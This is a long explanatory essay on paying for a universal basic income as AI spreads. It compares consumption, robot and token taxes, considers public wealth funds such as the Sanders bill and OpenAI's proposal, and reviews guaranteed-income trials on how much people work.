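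A consumption tax discourages saving less than a tax on investment returns does. With a 25% sales tax, $100 buys $80 worth of goods today. If the owner invests the $100 at 10%, it buys $88 worth next year, which is still 10% more. A 50% tax on the return would cut that gain to 5%. The consumption tax loses this advantage if people expect its rate to rise.

The drawback of a sales tax is that very rich people spend little of their income. An owner who receives $100 million and spends $5 million pays $1 million in sales tax, or 1% of income, while a worker who spends everything pays 20%. Equal payments can make up for this, because the owner still pays far more in dollars. When Daruich and Fernández fund their UBI by taxing consumption instead of wages, every generation gains on average. They attribute the gain to the switch away from taxing work rather than to the UBI.

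Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, expect consumption taxes to take over from labour taxes as labour income shrinks. In *The future of tax policy* (2026), a shorter version, they advise governments to treat AI services that people buy for themselves differently from AI that firms use in production. A general token tax treats both the same. A subscription to an AI tutor is ordinary consumption, but if a bakery uses AI to plan its deliveries, a token tax raises the price of bread, and a sales tax then applies to the higher price.

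Consumption taxes could also fail eventually. Korinek and Lockwood describe a later stage in which autonomous AI systems produce most output and use a growing share of it themselves, such as to build more machines. Human consumption would then be a small part of the economy. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing such systems to managing a fishery, where a larger catch today leaves fewer fish to breed, so how much to tax now depends on how willing people are to wait for later revenue.

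Land can't move or shrink, so a tax on its value doesn't reduce the supply. The current owner bears the whole burden, because buyers pay less for land that carries a future tax bill. But Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate from Trammell and Patel that less than 5% of income goes to owners of natural resources. Taxing away all of that share would fund less than half of a $12,000 UBI in the United States. It is also hard to separate the value of a site from the value of the building on it. Energy taxes are easier to collect because meters already record electricity use, but companies can reduce what they owe by building data centres where power is cheaper or designing chips that use less of it.

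### Why tax robots at all?

In 1971 Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that a government should generally avoid taxing the inputs that firms buy from one another, such as machines. These taxes make the economy produce less than it could, and the government can redistribute with less lost output by taxing households. But their theorem assumes that the government can set a separate tax rate for every kind of labour, whereas actual income taxes treat an engineer and a machine operator with the same income alike.

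Suppose an operator earns $800 a week by working 40 hours at $20 an hour. An engineer on $80 an hour can earn the same in ten hours. If the government gives generous support to people who earn $800 a week, the engineer may cut back to ten hours and collect it too. A robot tax narrows the gap in hourly pay. If the operator's wage rose to $22 and the engineer's fell to $76, the engineer would have to work nearly 12 hours to match the operator's income. That would make cutting back less attractive, so the government could give operators more support.

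Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2017), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, use this reasoning in a model where robots replace routine workers and make other workers more productive. In the 2020 revision, the best robot tax is 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the next and 0.6% in the third. It drops to zero once the routine workers who chose their occupations before the policy have retired. Younger people can still choose, and supporting routine pay would draw more of them into work that machines are taking over. The plan requires governments to commit to this schedule, because each later government would want to help the routine workers of its time.

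Bill Gates has proposed a robot tax to replace the income tax that displaced workers no longer pay. In Rebelo and colleagues' model, automation raises total tax revenue, so a robot tax isn't needed for that purpose. It could be if the gains went to owners whom the government could not tax.

In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Costinot and Werning (2022) need fewer assumptions about how robots work. They show that the best robot tax depends mainly on how robots change wages at different points in the wage distribution, and they take those changes from Acemoglu and Restrepo's research on robots in the United States. Their April 2022 draft put the tax at 3.78% to 6.42%. By publication the range was 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value, according to the MIT news article *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022). Costinot and Werning also find that the best tax may fall as robots spread, because each additional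 robot then changes wages less.

In *Optimal Taxation of Robots*, Thuemmel (2023) finds a different pattern, in which it is optimal to subsidise robots while they are expensive and tax them once they become cheap. But he also finds that reforming the income tax achieves most of the possible benefit, and that taxing robots differently from other equipment adds almost no further benefit.

Beraja and Zorzi (2022), in *Inefficient Automation*, make a stronger case for intervening. Their argument is based on displaced workers being unable to borrow, so it holds even for someone who doesn't want more equality. Suppose automating a job costs the worker $20,000 this year and brings later gains worth $25,000 today to a firm that can borrow easily. The firm will automate, although losing the money this year may hurt the worker as much as losing $30,000 would hurt someone with savings. In their model,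 slowing automation improves welfare by 4%, and the gains are still important when social insurance is generous. The benefit comes from giving workers time to move to other jobs, which supports making the tax temporary. Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, also calculate temporary taxes on technologies that replace routine jobs.

None of these taxes would pay for a UBI. Even if firms spent 5% of GDP on the taxed machines, a 5% tax would raise only 0.25% of GDP, a fortieth of the cost of a UBI of $12,000 per adult. Raising the rate would leave less spending to tax. In *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), a tax high enough to prevent automation raises no money. Using a robot tax to discourage automation therefore conflicts with using it to raise money. A tax on profits does raise money, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas found that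 it doesn't change firms' decisions to automate.

These robot models mostly concern machines that replace lower-paid routine workers. If AI replaces well-paid office workers first, the usual reason for a robot tax would count against taxing AI. Growiec and colleagues cite their own related work, in which taxing AI may become the best policy once office workers are worse off than manual workers. If AI replaced both groups, the tax would have no wages left to protect, and ownership would matter more than relative pay.

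### When the owners live abroad

Capital moves between countries more easily than workers do. Suppose a data centre earns a 10% return before tax, which one country taxes at 40% and its neighbour at 20%. Owners keep 6% in the first country and 8% in the second, so they build in the second. Investment in the first country falls until the scarcity of data centres pushes the return there up to 13.3%, which leaves owners the same 8% after tax. Firms in the high-tax country then pay more for computing, and part of the tax burden falls on their workers and customers.

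Companies can also move profits without moving machines. An AI company might sell $1 billion of subscriptions in a country and pay $900 million of that to its own subsidiary in a tax haven for the right to use the model. That country can then tax at most $100 million as profit. A sales tax is harder to escape because it applies to the whole $1 billion, although customers pay much of it through higher prices. Growiec and colleagues mention a proposal to base companies' contributions to a public fund on their sales in each country, which would weaken the incentive to relocate.

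International agreements can limit this competition, but they depend on the cooperation of the countries where the companies are based. In 2021 more than 130 countries backed a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of large multinationals, but in June 2025 the G7 agreed to exempt American groups from two of its main enforcement rules. Since most of the leading AI companies are American, the exemption covers much of the income that other governments would most like to tax. The United States could tax those companies heavily on its own, but it would have little reason to share the money with people in other countries who lost their jobs.

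Measures of domestic inequality can be misleading for a country that imports its AI. Suppose three people earn $20,000, $20,000 and $80,000. A foreign AI company then takes over the third person's business, and that person's income falls to $20,000. The Gini coefficient falls from 0.33 to zero, while average income halves. Growiec and colleagues make the general point that when profits go abroad, inequality at home may fall, but only because there is less income to share.

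Such a country can still tax land, electricity, consumption and any data centres on its territory. A token tax has an advantage here because it can apply wherever the customer is. Whether the foreign company bears any of it depends on competition. A company with high profit margins might absorb part of the tax to keep its customers, but one that already sells at cost would have to pass it on, and local firms would then pay more for AI than their foreign competitors.

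Money from outside the economy would raise local demand more than redistributing the income that remains there. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) describes an economy that pays for AI models, where residents spend part of any outside transfer at home and the rest on imports. If they spend 60 cents of each dollar at home, a transfer of $100 adds $60 to local demand before any further effects. A UBI funded by a domestic tax brings in no new money, but it can raise local spending if the poor spend more of each dollar on local goods than the rich do.

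A worldwide basic income of $1,000 a year for each of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people would cost about $8 trillion, or around 7% of world output. Paying every American adult $12,000 a year would take a larger share of American GDP, and $1,000 would transform many lives in the poorest countries. But no world authority can collect a tax to fund it, and the countries with the most AI wealth would have to give away far more than they got back. A country that can't tax foreign owners could instead buy shares in their companies, if it had the money before the shares became too expensive.

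## Would a share in capital serve people better than a payment?

A government can buy shares in companies at home and abroad, and its people then collect part of the profits as owners. Universal basic capital would give everyone such a share. Berggruen and Gardels recommend it in *Universal Basic Capital* because wages may no longer spread prosperity as well as they used to.

### How owning a share differs from taxing it

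Suppose a country's capital earns $40,000 a year per person. If the government taxes that income at 30% and divides the revenue equally, everyone gets $12,000. They get the same amount if the government instead holds 30% of the capital on their behalf and passes on the earnings. Growiec and colleagues find that the two policies distribute income in the same way, provided the tax-funded payment rises in line with capital income.

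The income from a share in capital rises automatically with capital income. If capital income doubles, 30% of the capital earns twice as much, whereas a legislature has to vote to raise a fixed basic income. But if capital income fell by half, the share would pay only $6,000, while a government that had promised everyone $12,000 would have to borrow the rest or find another tax.

Economists call universal basic capital a form of predistribution, because it changes who owns assets before those assets produce income. The government must first acquire the assets. If it put 1% of American GDP, about $320 billion, into shares every year and reinvested a 7% annual return, it would need about 14 years to build a $7 trillion fund. It could instead borrow the money and buy the shares at once, but then people would gain only the difference between the return on the shares and the interest on the debt.

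### Shares as insurance against AI

Korinek and Lockwood see public stakes in AI companies as insurance against uncertainty about how far AI will advance. If AI stalls, the shares earn little, but most people still earn wages that the government can tax. If AI takes over most work, the shares should pay the most just as revenue from taxing wages largely disappears.

Suppose a clerk earns $50,000 and has $20,000 of AI shares in a public account that pays out 5% of its value each year. If AI does worse than expected and the shares lose half their value, the account pays $500 a year, but the clerk still has a job. If AI takes the job and the shares rise tenfold, the account pays $10,000 a year. That replaces a fifth of the lost wage, so the account would have to start several times larger to support the clerk without other income.

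The insurance fails if a worker loses their job to AI and their shares fall anyway. This could happen if competition between AI companies passes the gains on to customers, or if the profits go to companies the account doesn't hold. If nearly all income goes to the owners of physical capital, as Growiec and colleagues predict, a fund that held only AI model developers would own the wrong companies. A fund that also held chipmakers, data centres and ordinary businesses would be safer.

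Korinek and Lockwood also argue that public stakes can raise money without discouraging investment. Suppose a data centre costs $100 million and earns $6 million a year. If a tax takes half the earnings, investors get a 3% return and may not build it. If the government pays for half of the data centre instead, the investors put in $50 million and receive $3 million, which is still 6%. But the government first has to raise its own $50 million, and the tax it uses may do some harm.

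In theory, a surprise levy on existing capital would do less damage than a continuing tax on its returns, because the owners can't undo investments they have already made. Korinek and Lockwood consider such a levy impractical, because investors who had seen one would fear another and invest less.

### Why people couldn't sell their shares

A government could pay people cash and let them buy shares themselves. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, take this option seriously because people would be free to buy a family farm instead, or nothing at all. They also give reasons to provide the capital directly. People may save too little or invest badly, and a large fund can buy into private companies that are closed to small savers. Widespread ownership might also protect everyone from a few very rich people with too much political power, a benefit that people don't consider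 when deciding whether to save.

These reasons also count against letting people sell their shares. Growiec and colleagues warn that universal basic capital would stop reducing inequality if people could transfer their holdings or accumulate other people's. Russia's privatisation in the 1990s shows the risk. The government gave every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies, many people sold theirs cheaply because they needed cash, and ownership soon became very concentrated.

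In 1994 the economist John Roemer proposed a way to give citizens shares without letting anyone buy up those of the poor. Citizens would receive coupons that they could exchange for shares but never for money, and the coupons would return to the state when their holders died. People could choose their investments and collect the dividends.

If people can't sell their capital, they can't use it in an emergency. Someone with $20,000 in a locked account and a $3,000 rent debt is still in trouble, because the account pays only $1,000 a year. For a household like that, universal basic capital is in practice a small basic income that rises and falls with the stock market.

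### Funds, accounts and computing power

In a public wealth fund, such as the Alaskan oil fund that pays residents a yearly dividend, the state casts the votes that come with the shares. With individual accounts, people own the shares themselves, so they could vote them. Amodei's "universal capital accounts" would presumably work like this. Growiec and colleagues describe a mixture of the two, in which large companies hand over part of their stock market value to a public fund, which then issues an equal "supershare" to everyone.

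The United States has already started individual accounts on a small scale. Under a 2025 law, the government deposits $1,000 in an account that tracks the stock market for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. At 7% a year, that would grow to about $3,400 by age 18, and a 5% annual payout would then provide about $170 a year.

A right to computing power, such as Altman's "universal basic compute", is a share in one kind of capital, and its value depends on how the right is defined. In the earlier token example, the price of a million tokens fell from $10 to 10 cents while use rose twentyfold. A right to a million tokens would lose 99% of its value, while a right to a fixed fraction of all tokens would lose 80%. A right to time on the chips might gain value if hardware became the bottleneck, as Growiec and colleagues expect, but chips wear out and someone would have to pay to replace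 them.

### What OpenAI and the White House have proposed

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, published in April 2026, proposes a public wealth fund that would give every citizen, including people with no investments, "a stake in AI-driven economic growth". It leaves policymakers and AI companies to work out the funding together, according to a line quoted by Futurism, and Tech Policy Press calls the mechanisms vague. The Decoder reports that the same document treats access to AI as a basic need comparable to literacy or electricity. That is an argument for cheap access, which people could have without owning any computing power.

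OpenAI describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". By 9 June it had received more than 400 responses and was considering who should receive research grants of up to $100,000. In July, Altman was floating a more definite version in which each leading AI company would give 5% of its shares to American public funds, according to a Financial Times report covered by Moon (2026) in Engadget. The Fulcrum estimates that such gifts from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Nvidia and Meta would be worth about $800 billion.

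Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic are offering shares as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. If a gift of 5% made the government reluctant to regulate a company or let it fail, the other shareholders could gain more than they gave up.

President Trump has also backed the general idea of public stakes in AI companies, telling reporters in June 2026 that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would become a partner in the companies, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). His administration already held stakes in Intel and IBM, but Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, found no legal mechanism for giving the public shares in AI companies.

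Trump ordered plans for a national wealth fund in February 2025, without mentioning AI as a reason. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* quotes Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, who points out that no formal fund exists and that an executive order can't create one. In October 2026, *Silicon Valley Socialism*, by the blogger Cameron, still described an AI wealth fund as an idea under discussion. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares on the stock market.

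### The American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of large AI companies. He introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. It would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI data centres, AI chips and other computing equipment, advanced robots or large AI models. A model counts as large if its training took at least 10²⁵ operations. Companies that also do other business would have 90 days to split off the AI part, and only that part would owe the bill's tax.

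The company would pay in new shares. *An End to AI Competition?*, from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would have to create another 100 for the Treasury. Someone who had owned 10% of the company would then own 5%. Rich households own most shares, so they would bear most of the loss. A company that underpaid would owe the Treasury 60% instead of 50%.

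Because of the threshold, a company with AI sales of $199 million would owe nothing, and one with $201 million would lose half its shares to the government. Start-ups would have good reason to stay small or to sell themselves to a company that had already handed over half its shares.

Sanders calls the levy a one-time tax, but the Treasury would also receive a free share for every share the company issued later, including those it gave to staff. Suppose an AI company sells $1 billion of new shares to build a data centre. Private investors provide all the money, but they and the existing private owners together still hold only half of the company. They gain only if the data centre adds more than $2 billion to the company's value. Paying for the data centre out of profits avoids this problem, because half of those profits already belong to the fund. But AI companies are "cash-hungry" (Fortune,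 2026), and many have no profits. Korinek and Lockwood's point that public stakes needn't discourage investment therefore doesn't apply to this bill.

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund, cast its votes and appoint directors to the companies' boards. The president would choose the commission's seven members from lists drawn up by the leaders of the Senate and the House, with at most four from one party.

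The bill would authorise annual spending of 5% of the fund's average value, minus running costs. Congress would still have to vote for the money and could spend it on health care, education or housing instead of cheques, so nobody would have a right to a dividend.

Sanders is the only sponsor of the bill, S. 4825. It went to the Senate Finance Committee on the day he introduced it, and BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists no later action. Roll Call described it as unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, Sanders will have to reintroduce it.

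### What a fund could pay

The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. The arithmetic is right if the fund is worth $7 trillion, which depends on how much of a company like Google or Microsoft counts as AI. The table uses an assumed population of 340 million and a payout of 5%.

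| Fund | Value | Yearly payout | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI, at $850 billion | $42.5 billion | $2.1 billion | $6 a person |
| 5% of the leading AI companies | $800 billion | $40 billion | $120 a person |
| 50% of AI companies under the Sanders bill | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,030 a person |
| Fund large enough for a $12,000 UBI | $65 trillion | $3.2 trillion | $12,000 an adult |

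A $65 trillion fund would be worth roughly as much as all the companies on American stock exchanges. If it held half of each AI company, those companies would have to be worth $130 trillion in total, which is more than the world produces in a year. At 10% growth a year after dividends, the Sanders fund would take about 23 years to reach $65 trillion. By then $12,000 would buy less, and it would also seem meagre in a much richer country. A public fund could therefore top up wages or a tax-funded payment long before it could replace them.

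Even $1,000 a person may be hard to pay in cash. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from the companies' dividends, since the fund would not sell its shares. But a company pays the same dividend on every share, so for the fund to receive $350 billion on its half of the shares, the AI companies would have to pay out $700 billion. The whole S&P 500 paid about $630 billion in dividends in 2024. Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies don't make a profit yet, and the fund could collect little from them until they did.

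### When AI shares fall

AI companies have "uncertain prospects", as Fortune notes, so their shares could fall a long way. If the Sanders fund lost a quarter of its value, it would be worth $5.25 trillion and the yearly payment would drop to about $770.

The bill would soften the fall slightly by averaging the fund's month-end values over the budget year. If prices fell by a quarter three months before the year ended and stayed at that level, the payment would be about $965 that year and $770 the next. Averaging over five years would spread the loss further.

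Most households could cope with losing $260 a year, but people living on $12,000 from a fund like this would lose $3,000 in the same fall. They might also lose their jobs at the same time, because a collapse in AI investment could cause a recession. The shares insure people against being replaced by successful AI, but make an AI crash worse for them. Similarly, Futurism objects to OpenAI's fund because it would tie people's welfare to the technology industry's booms and busts.

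The public would own half of the shares, so it would bear half of any fall in their value. Sanders's office says that the companies, not the government, would bear any losses. This is true only in that the Treasury would have paid nothing for its shares and the bill bans using the fund to rescue failing companies.

### Companies that move abroad

Ownership is harder for companies to escape than a tax. If a company had already given half its shares to a wealth fund, it could move to Singapore and the fund would still own those shares and receive half of the dividends. Shifting profits to a subsidiary in a tax haven wouldn't help, because the fund would own half of the subsidiary too. Trammell and Ho count this as an advantage of both wealth funds and individual accounts over a UBI, which relies on taxing companies where they do business.

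Companies could still try to leave before the levy. Under the bill, an American AI company that merged into a foreign one would usually still count as American if its old shareholders owned more than half of the new company. It would also count if its managers mostly stayed in the United States along with at least a quarter of its staff, payroll, assets or income. Companies with substantial business in their new home country would be exempt from this rule. The rule would do less to stop founders from starting their next company abroad, since the US government would struggle to make a foreign company issue it shares. Smaller countries would find this harder because few AI companies are based there.

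### The state as owner and regulator

A government that owns AI companies loses money when it regulates them strictly. If a safety rule cut the value of the companies in the Sanders fund by $1 trillion, the fund would lose $500 billion, and each person's payment would fall by about $74 a year. A government might hesitate to impose such a rule shortly before an election. DeHaven adds that the government buys from these companies, investigates them and can prosecute them, so it could not be neutral.

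Governments already have some financial interest in corporate profits. The United States, for example, taxes them at 21%. A fund would make that interest stronger and more visible, especially if voters received a cheque each year. The same safety rule would cost the public a tenth as much with Altman's 5% stake as under the Sanders bill. A smaller stake therefore creates less of a conflict of interest, but it also pays people far less.

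Sanders wants the voting power as much as the money. He told reporters that the commission could stop decisions that would lead to widespread job losses. The fund would hold exactly half of every class of share, including any that give founders extra votes. It could therefore block anything that needed a majority, and could pass its own proposals with the support of only a few other shareholders.

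The commission would have to promote workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency, but it would not have to seek high returns. The directors it appointed could pursue these goals even when doing so hurt the company financially, and shareholders could not sue them for it. If their decisions protected jobs but cut the companies' value by 20%, the yearly payment would fall from $1,030 to about $820. Many people might accept that trade, but they should expect a fund that also slows automation to pay a smaller dividend.

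The American Action Forum fears that politicians would use the votes for their own ends, and that suppliers would court the White House instead of making better products. The bill would partly guard against this by giving commissioners five-year terms, letting the president remove them only for failings such as neglect of duty, and requiring the commission to publish its votes every quarter. However, the Senate majority leader would draw up the lists of candidates for four of the seven seats, and the Speaker of the House would draw up the lists for the other three. If one party held both Congress and the presidency, its leaders would control every nomination, although at most four commissioners could belong to that party.

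The bill could also weaken competition. American law generally bars one person from sitting on the boards of two competing companies, because the companies might stop competing. The commission would appoint directors across the whole industry. The bill forbids it to coordinate rivals, but American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the ban when all the directors have the same goals. Large index funds also own shares in many rivals, but far less than half of each.

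Shares without votes would remove most of these problems. The fund would collect the same dividends, and politicians would have no votes to misuse. But the private owners could decide to pay no dividends, and a fund that couldn't sell its shares would have no way to turn its wealth into income.

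## Do people work less when they receive unconditional cash?

People who get a regular payment depend less on their wages, whether the money comes from taxes or a public fund. If they work less, the country produces less and the government collects less tax, so each dollar paid out costs the public more than a dollar. Researchers have run dozens of trials since 2017 to measure this response, nearly all with a guaranteed income rather than a UBI.

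### What theory predicts

Suppose a cleaner earns $600 a week for 40 hours at $15 an hour, and starts receiving an extra $230 a week in unconditional cash. If she keeps her hours, she has $830 a week. If she drops to 32 hours, she earns $120 less but still has $110 more than before. People with more money usually choose more of most things, including free time, which is called the income effect. The payment doesn't shrink as she earns more, so another hour of work still brings in $15 before tax, and any change in her hours comes only from being richer.

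Cash can also help people work more. A cleaner might turn down a better job because her car has broken down or a nursery requires a deposit, and cash could cover either expense. Someone who has lost a job might use the money to wait for a suitable one, which means longer without work but perhaps better pay afterwards.

Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2025), in *Basic income and labor supply*, built a model of job search in which unconditional cash can lead people to work more or less overall. A small payment makes people choosier about the jobs they accept, but a large one can make them less choosy, because people who already have enough to live on can afford to take a pleasant job that pays badly.

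### A thousand dollars a month in Texas and Illinois

Altman helped to finance the most informative trial. From November 2020 to October 2023, two charities paid $1,000 a month to 1,000 randomly chosen participants and $50 a month to the other 2,000. Participants were 21 to 40 years old and their household income averaged about $29,900, so the larger payment raised income by about 40%. The trial excluded people who received disability benefits or lived in subsidised housing, because the cash might have made them ineligible for that support.

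Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues explain in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024) that everyone received $50 a month before the draw, and that those who missed out on the $1,000 kept getting the $50. This gave them a reason to stay in touch, and 96% of participants still answered the main survey after two and a half years.

In the January 2026 revision of Vivalt and colleagues' paper, the larger payment lowered the share of people with a job by 4.1 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of about 1 to 7 points. In the control group, 63% had a job. The estimate combines employers' payroll records with survey answers from people who didn't share their records. Surveys alone show a fall of 2.3 points, and payroll records alone show 6.6. Vivalt and colleagues found no sign of a shift into freelance and gig work, which could have explained the difference because payroll records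 miss some of that work.

The effect grew over time. The Pathways to Work Evidence Clearinghouse, a US government service that grades studies and gives this one its top rating, reports a gap of 3.7 points in the payroll records after a year and a half and 7.0 points in the eleventh quarter. Once the payments stopped, the gap narrowed and was no longer statistically significant.

The trial began during the pandemic, when many people were out of work, and employment then rose in both groups. The cash slightly slowed the rise among recipients. *Key Findings*, a summary from OpenResearch, the organisation that led the research, reports that employment rose from 58% to 72% among people on $1,000 a month and from 59% to 74% among the other participants.

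Recipients worked 1.3 fewer hours a week than the control group, which averaged 30.3 hours, counting people without a job as working zero hours. Their partners cut their hours by about as much, for a combined reduction of 2.5 hours a week. Measuring only recipients' hours would therefore have missed around half of the reduction.

Leaving out the payments, people who received the larger payment had about $1,800 a year less income than they would have had with the smaller one, and their households had about $3,200 less. The larger payment was worth $11,400 a year more, so households earned 28 cents less for each extra dollar they received. They still ended up about $8,200 a year better off.

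Younger people account for much of the change. Recipients under 30 were about 4 percentage points less likely to have a job than the control group, while those over 30 were just as likely to work. Single parents worked 2.8 fewer hours a week. These subgroup results are less reliable because comparing many groups will produce some differences by chance.

### Better jobs, more study or more free time?

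A fall in work would matter less if people used the time to find better jobs or learn new skills. Vivalt and colleagues tested for both. They combined 35 measures of job quality, including benefits, training, stability and treatment by the boss, and found no improvement. Recipients' average pay was 13 cents an hour lower, a difference that could be due to chance. The data rule out a gain of more than 58 cents an hour.

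Recipients took longer to find work, with the average spell without a job lasting 8.6 months, compared with 7.8 in the control group. They were more likely to be looking for work but sent fewer applications, about 4.7 in three months compared with 5.5. They were no less likely to report obstacles such as a lack of transport or childcare. More of them thought about starting a business, but they were barely more likely to start one. Recipients in their twenties may have studied somewhat more, but the increase was too small to be sure of and would explain only part of their fall in work.

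Participants also logged whole days in 15-minute steps in a phone app diary. Recipients spent about 1.4 hours a week less on paid work, and the largest part of that time went to leisure. They also spent more time driving, not counting commuting. Time spent looking after children did not rise.

Recipients made very different decisions, which the averages don't show. OpenResearch describes a father who halved his 50-hour week to be with his four-year-old son, and a man who had been working 72 hours a week and stopped for a while to play video games. Another recipient, Lisa, took a low-paid job with good prospects and was earning close to six figures two years later. Her story fits the hope that cash leads to better work, but such cases were too rare, or too often offset by disappointments, to change the average.

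Recipients of a three-year payment spent nearly all of it as it arrived, either on goods or on time off. By the usual theory, which assumes careful planning, they should have saved about 90% of it and spent only $95 a month more than the control group, so the payment should have had little effect on work. A permanent payment could still reduce work by more, since quitting a job is less risky when the money won't stop.

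### What the lost work costs the public

The fall in earnings reduces tax revenue by about 4 cents for each dollar paid out, according to Vivalt and colleagues, so a dollar of support costs the public about $1.04. The main loss is in payroll taxes, because most recipients owe little income tax. At the combined American payroll tax rate of about 15%, a 28-cent fall in household earnings reduces revenue by roughly 4 cents.

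The other 24 cents are not a loss to the public in the same way. Economics for Inclusive Prosperity argues that recipients could have kept their old hours and taken the extra money, so those who cut back must have valued the time at least as much as the pay. This will look like waste to someone who wants the programme to raise measured incomes, since each dollar lifts household income by only 72 cents, but not to someone who cares about what recipients themselves want.

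A national UBI would cost more per dollar given out because it would need higher taxes. With an extra 30% tax on earnings, the same 28-cent fall in earnings would cost another 8 cents in lost tax revenue, for a total of about 12 cents. The tax would also reduce the reward for working, an effect that a trial funded by donations can't measure.

### Why two reviews reach opposite conclusions

Two reviews published in 2026 cover many of the same American pilots. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) counts 122 pilots that began between 2017 and 2025 and paid out $481 million. Thirty were randomised controlled trials with published results on employment. On average, cash raised employment by 0.8 percentage points in those 30, but lowered it by 3.2 points in the four largest. Corinth and Mayhew work at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative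 think tank. Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) draws on more than 40 pilots and concludes that cash strengthens employment. The organisation campaigns for cash payments and has funded some of the pilots.

Small samples explain much of the variation between trials. Half of the 30 trials had 151 recipients or fewer. In a trial where 150 people get the cash and 175 do not, and about half of each group has a job, chance alone can easily shift the result by 11 percentage points in either direction. The results range from a fall of 18.9 points to a rise of 20. Corinth and Mayhew's average of +0.8 gives each trial the same weight. Weighting the results they list by the number of recipients gives an average of −0.4.

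Chance should scatter the results of small trials around the true effect, however, and the 26 smaller trials average +1.4 points. That average would be fairly unlikely if the true effect were about −3. One possible explanation is attrition, the share of participants who drop out or stop answering, which averaged 37% in the 26 trials where it is known.

Suppose a trial has 100 people in each group, half of each group has a job, and the cash has no effect on employment. In the group that gets the cash, 40 of those with jobs answer the last survey, but only 25 of those without jobs do. Employment among those who answer is then 62%. If people in the other group are equally likely to answer whether or not they work, their figure stays at 50%, and the cash appears to raise employment by 12 points. If recipients with jobs were instead less likely to answer because they were busy, the cash would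 appear to lower employment.

Two of the four largest trials have the same weakness.

| Trial | Payment | Recipients | Share who answered | Effect on employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas and Illinois | $1,000 a month for three years | 1,000 | 96% | −4.1 points |
| Los Angeles | $1,000 a month for one year | 3,202 | about 45% | −4 points |
| Compton, California | about $450 a month for two years | 695 | about 50% | −5 points |
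| Chelsea, Massachusetts | $200 to $400 a month for nine months | 1,067 | about 96% | +0.2 points |

The average of −3.2 therefore relies on two trials that lost about half their participants. Chelsea, one of the other two, paid much less and for less than a year, so it is unsurprising that people there kept their jobs. Most of the reliable American evidence on large payments that last for years comes from Texas and Illinois.

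Landry (2024), in *Guaranteed Income In The Wild*, was stricter about which trials to include. He left out Los Angeles and added Baby's First Years, which paid new mothers $333 a month. He combined four studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones, and estimated that the payments reduced employment by 1.26 percentage points and working time by about half an hour a week. Landry's employer, the Jain Family Institute, supports guaranteed income, yet his estimate is also negative. It is smaller partly because three of the four trials paid much less than $1,000 a month, and he wrote before the Texas and Illinois figures were revised.

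Results also depend on how employment is defined. The Baltimore trial counted unpaid care at home as employment, and Corinth and Mayhew could not separate it from paid work. The Economic Security Project often reports full-time work, which can rise while the number of people with any job stays the same. It reports that full-time work among recipients in Ithaca, New York, rose 10 points over a year. Corinth and Mayhew list the same trial as having no effect, because they count any paid job and compare recipients with the control group.

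The two reviews differ most in what they accept as evidence. Economic Security Project combines randomised trials with before-and-after figures and participants' own accounts. For example, it reports that employment in a Seattle pilot rose from 37% to 66%, but many people were finding jobs at the time as the pandemic eased. A before-and-after comparison of the Texas and Illinois trial would show that $1,000 a month raised employment by 14 points, even though employment rose by 15 points in the control group, which received only $50 a month.

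It also reports that full-time work increased substantially in nearly 60% of the programmes with relevant findings. This count gives a pilot with 110 recipients the same weight as one with 3,202. In a recovering job market, most programmes would show some increase even if the cash had no effect.

The Economic Security Project adds that people who cut their hours often gave up a second or third job to be with their children. Some parents did, but in Texas and Illinois the fall came mostly from people leaving their main job. Cash may still help some groups to work. Denver's trial, which reported the 20-point gain, paid homeless people. A phone or a place to wash may improve their chances of getting a job more than it would a typical low-paid worker's.

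### Trials in Finland and Germany

In 2017 and 2018, Finland replaced the unemployment benefit of 2,000 randomly chosen people with €560 a month, about the same amount after tax. They no longer had to look for work, and they kept the money if they found a job. Because the payment left people without a job no richer, the trial mainly tested whether they would take one if it paid better. Taking a job at €2,000 a month raised a recipient's disposable income by about €1,150, compared with €690 for someone on the ordinary benefit.

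The results disappointed people who blame unemployment on welfare traps. Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen (2021), in *Removing Welfare Traps*, found that recipients worked 1.5 days more in the first year than the control group, which worked 49 days. That difference could easily be due to chance. Recipients worked 6.6 days more in the second year, but by then a reform had tightened the rules for unemployment benefit and affected the two groups differently. Many recipients had been out of work for a long time or had only a basic education, so they probably could not get the jobs from which they would have gained the most.

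The trial also casts doubt on the view that unemployed people need pressure to look for work. Recipients could ignore the employment office without penalty, yet many kept taking part in its programmes, probably because these paid a supplement.

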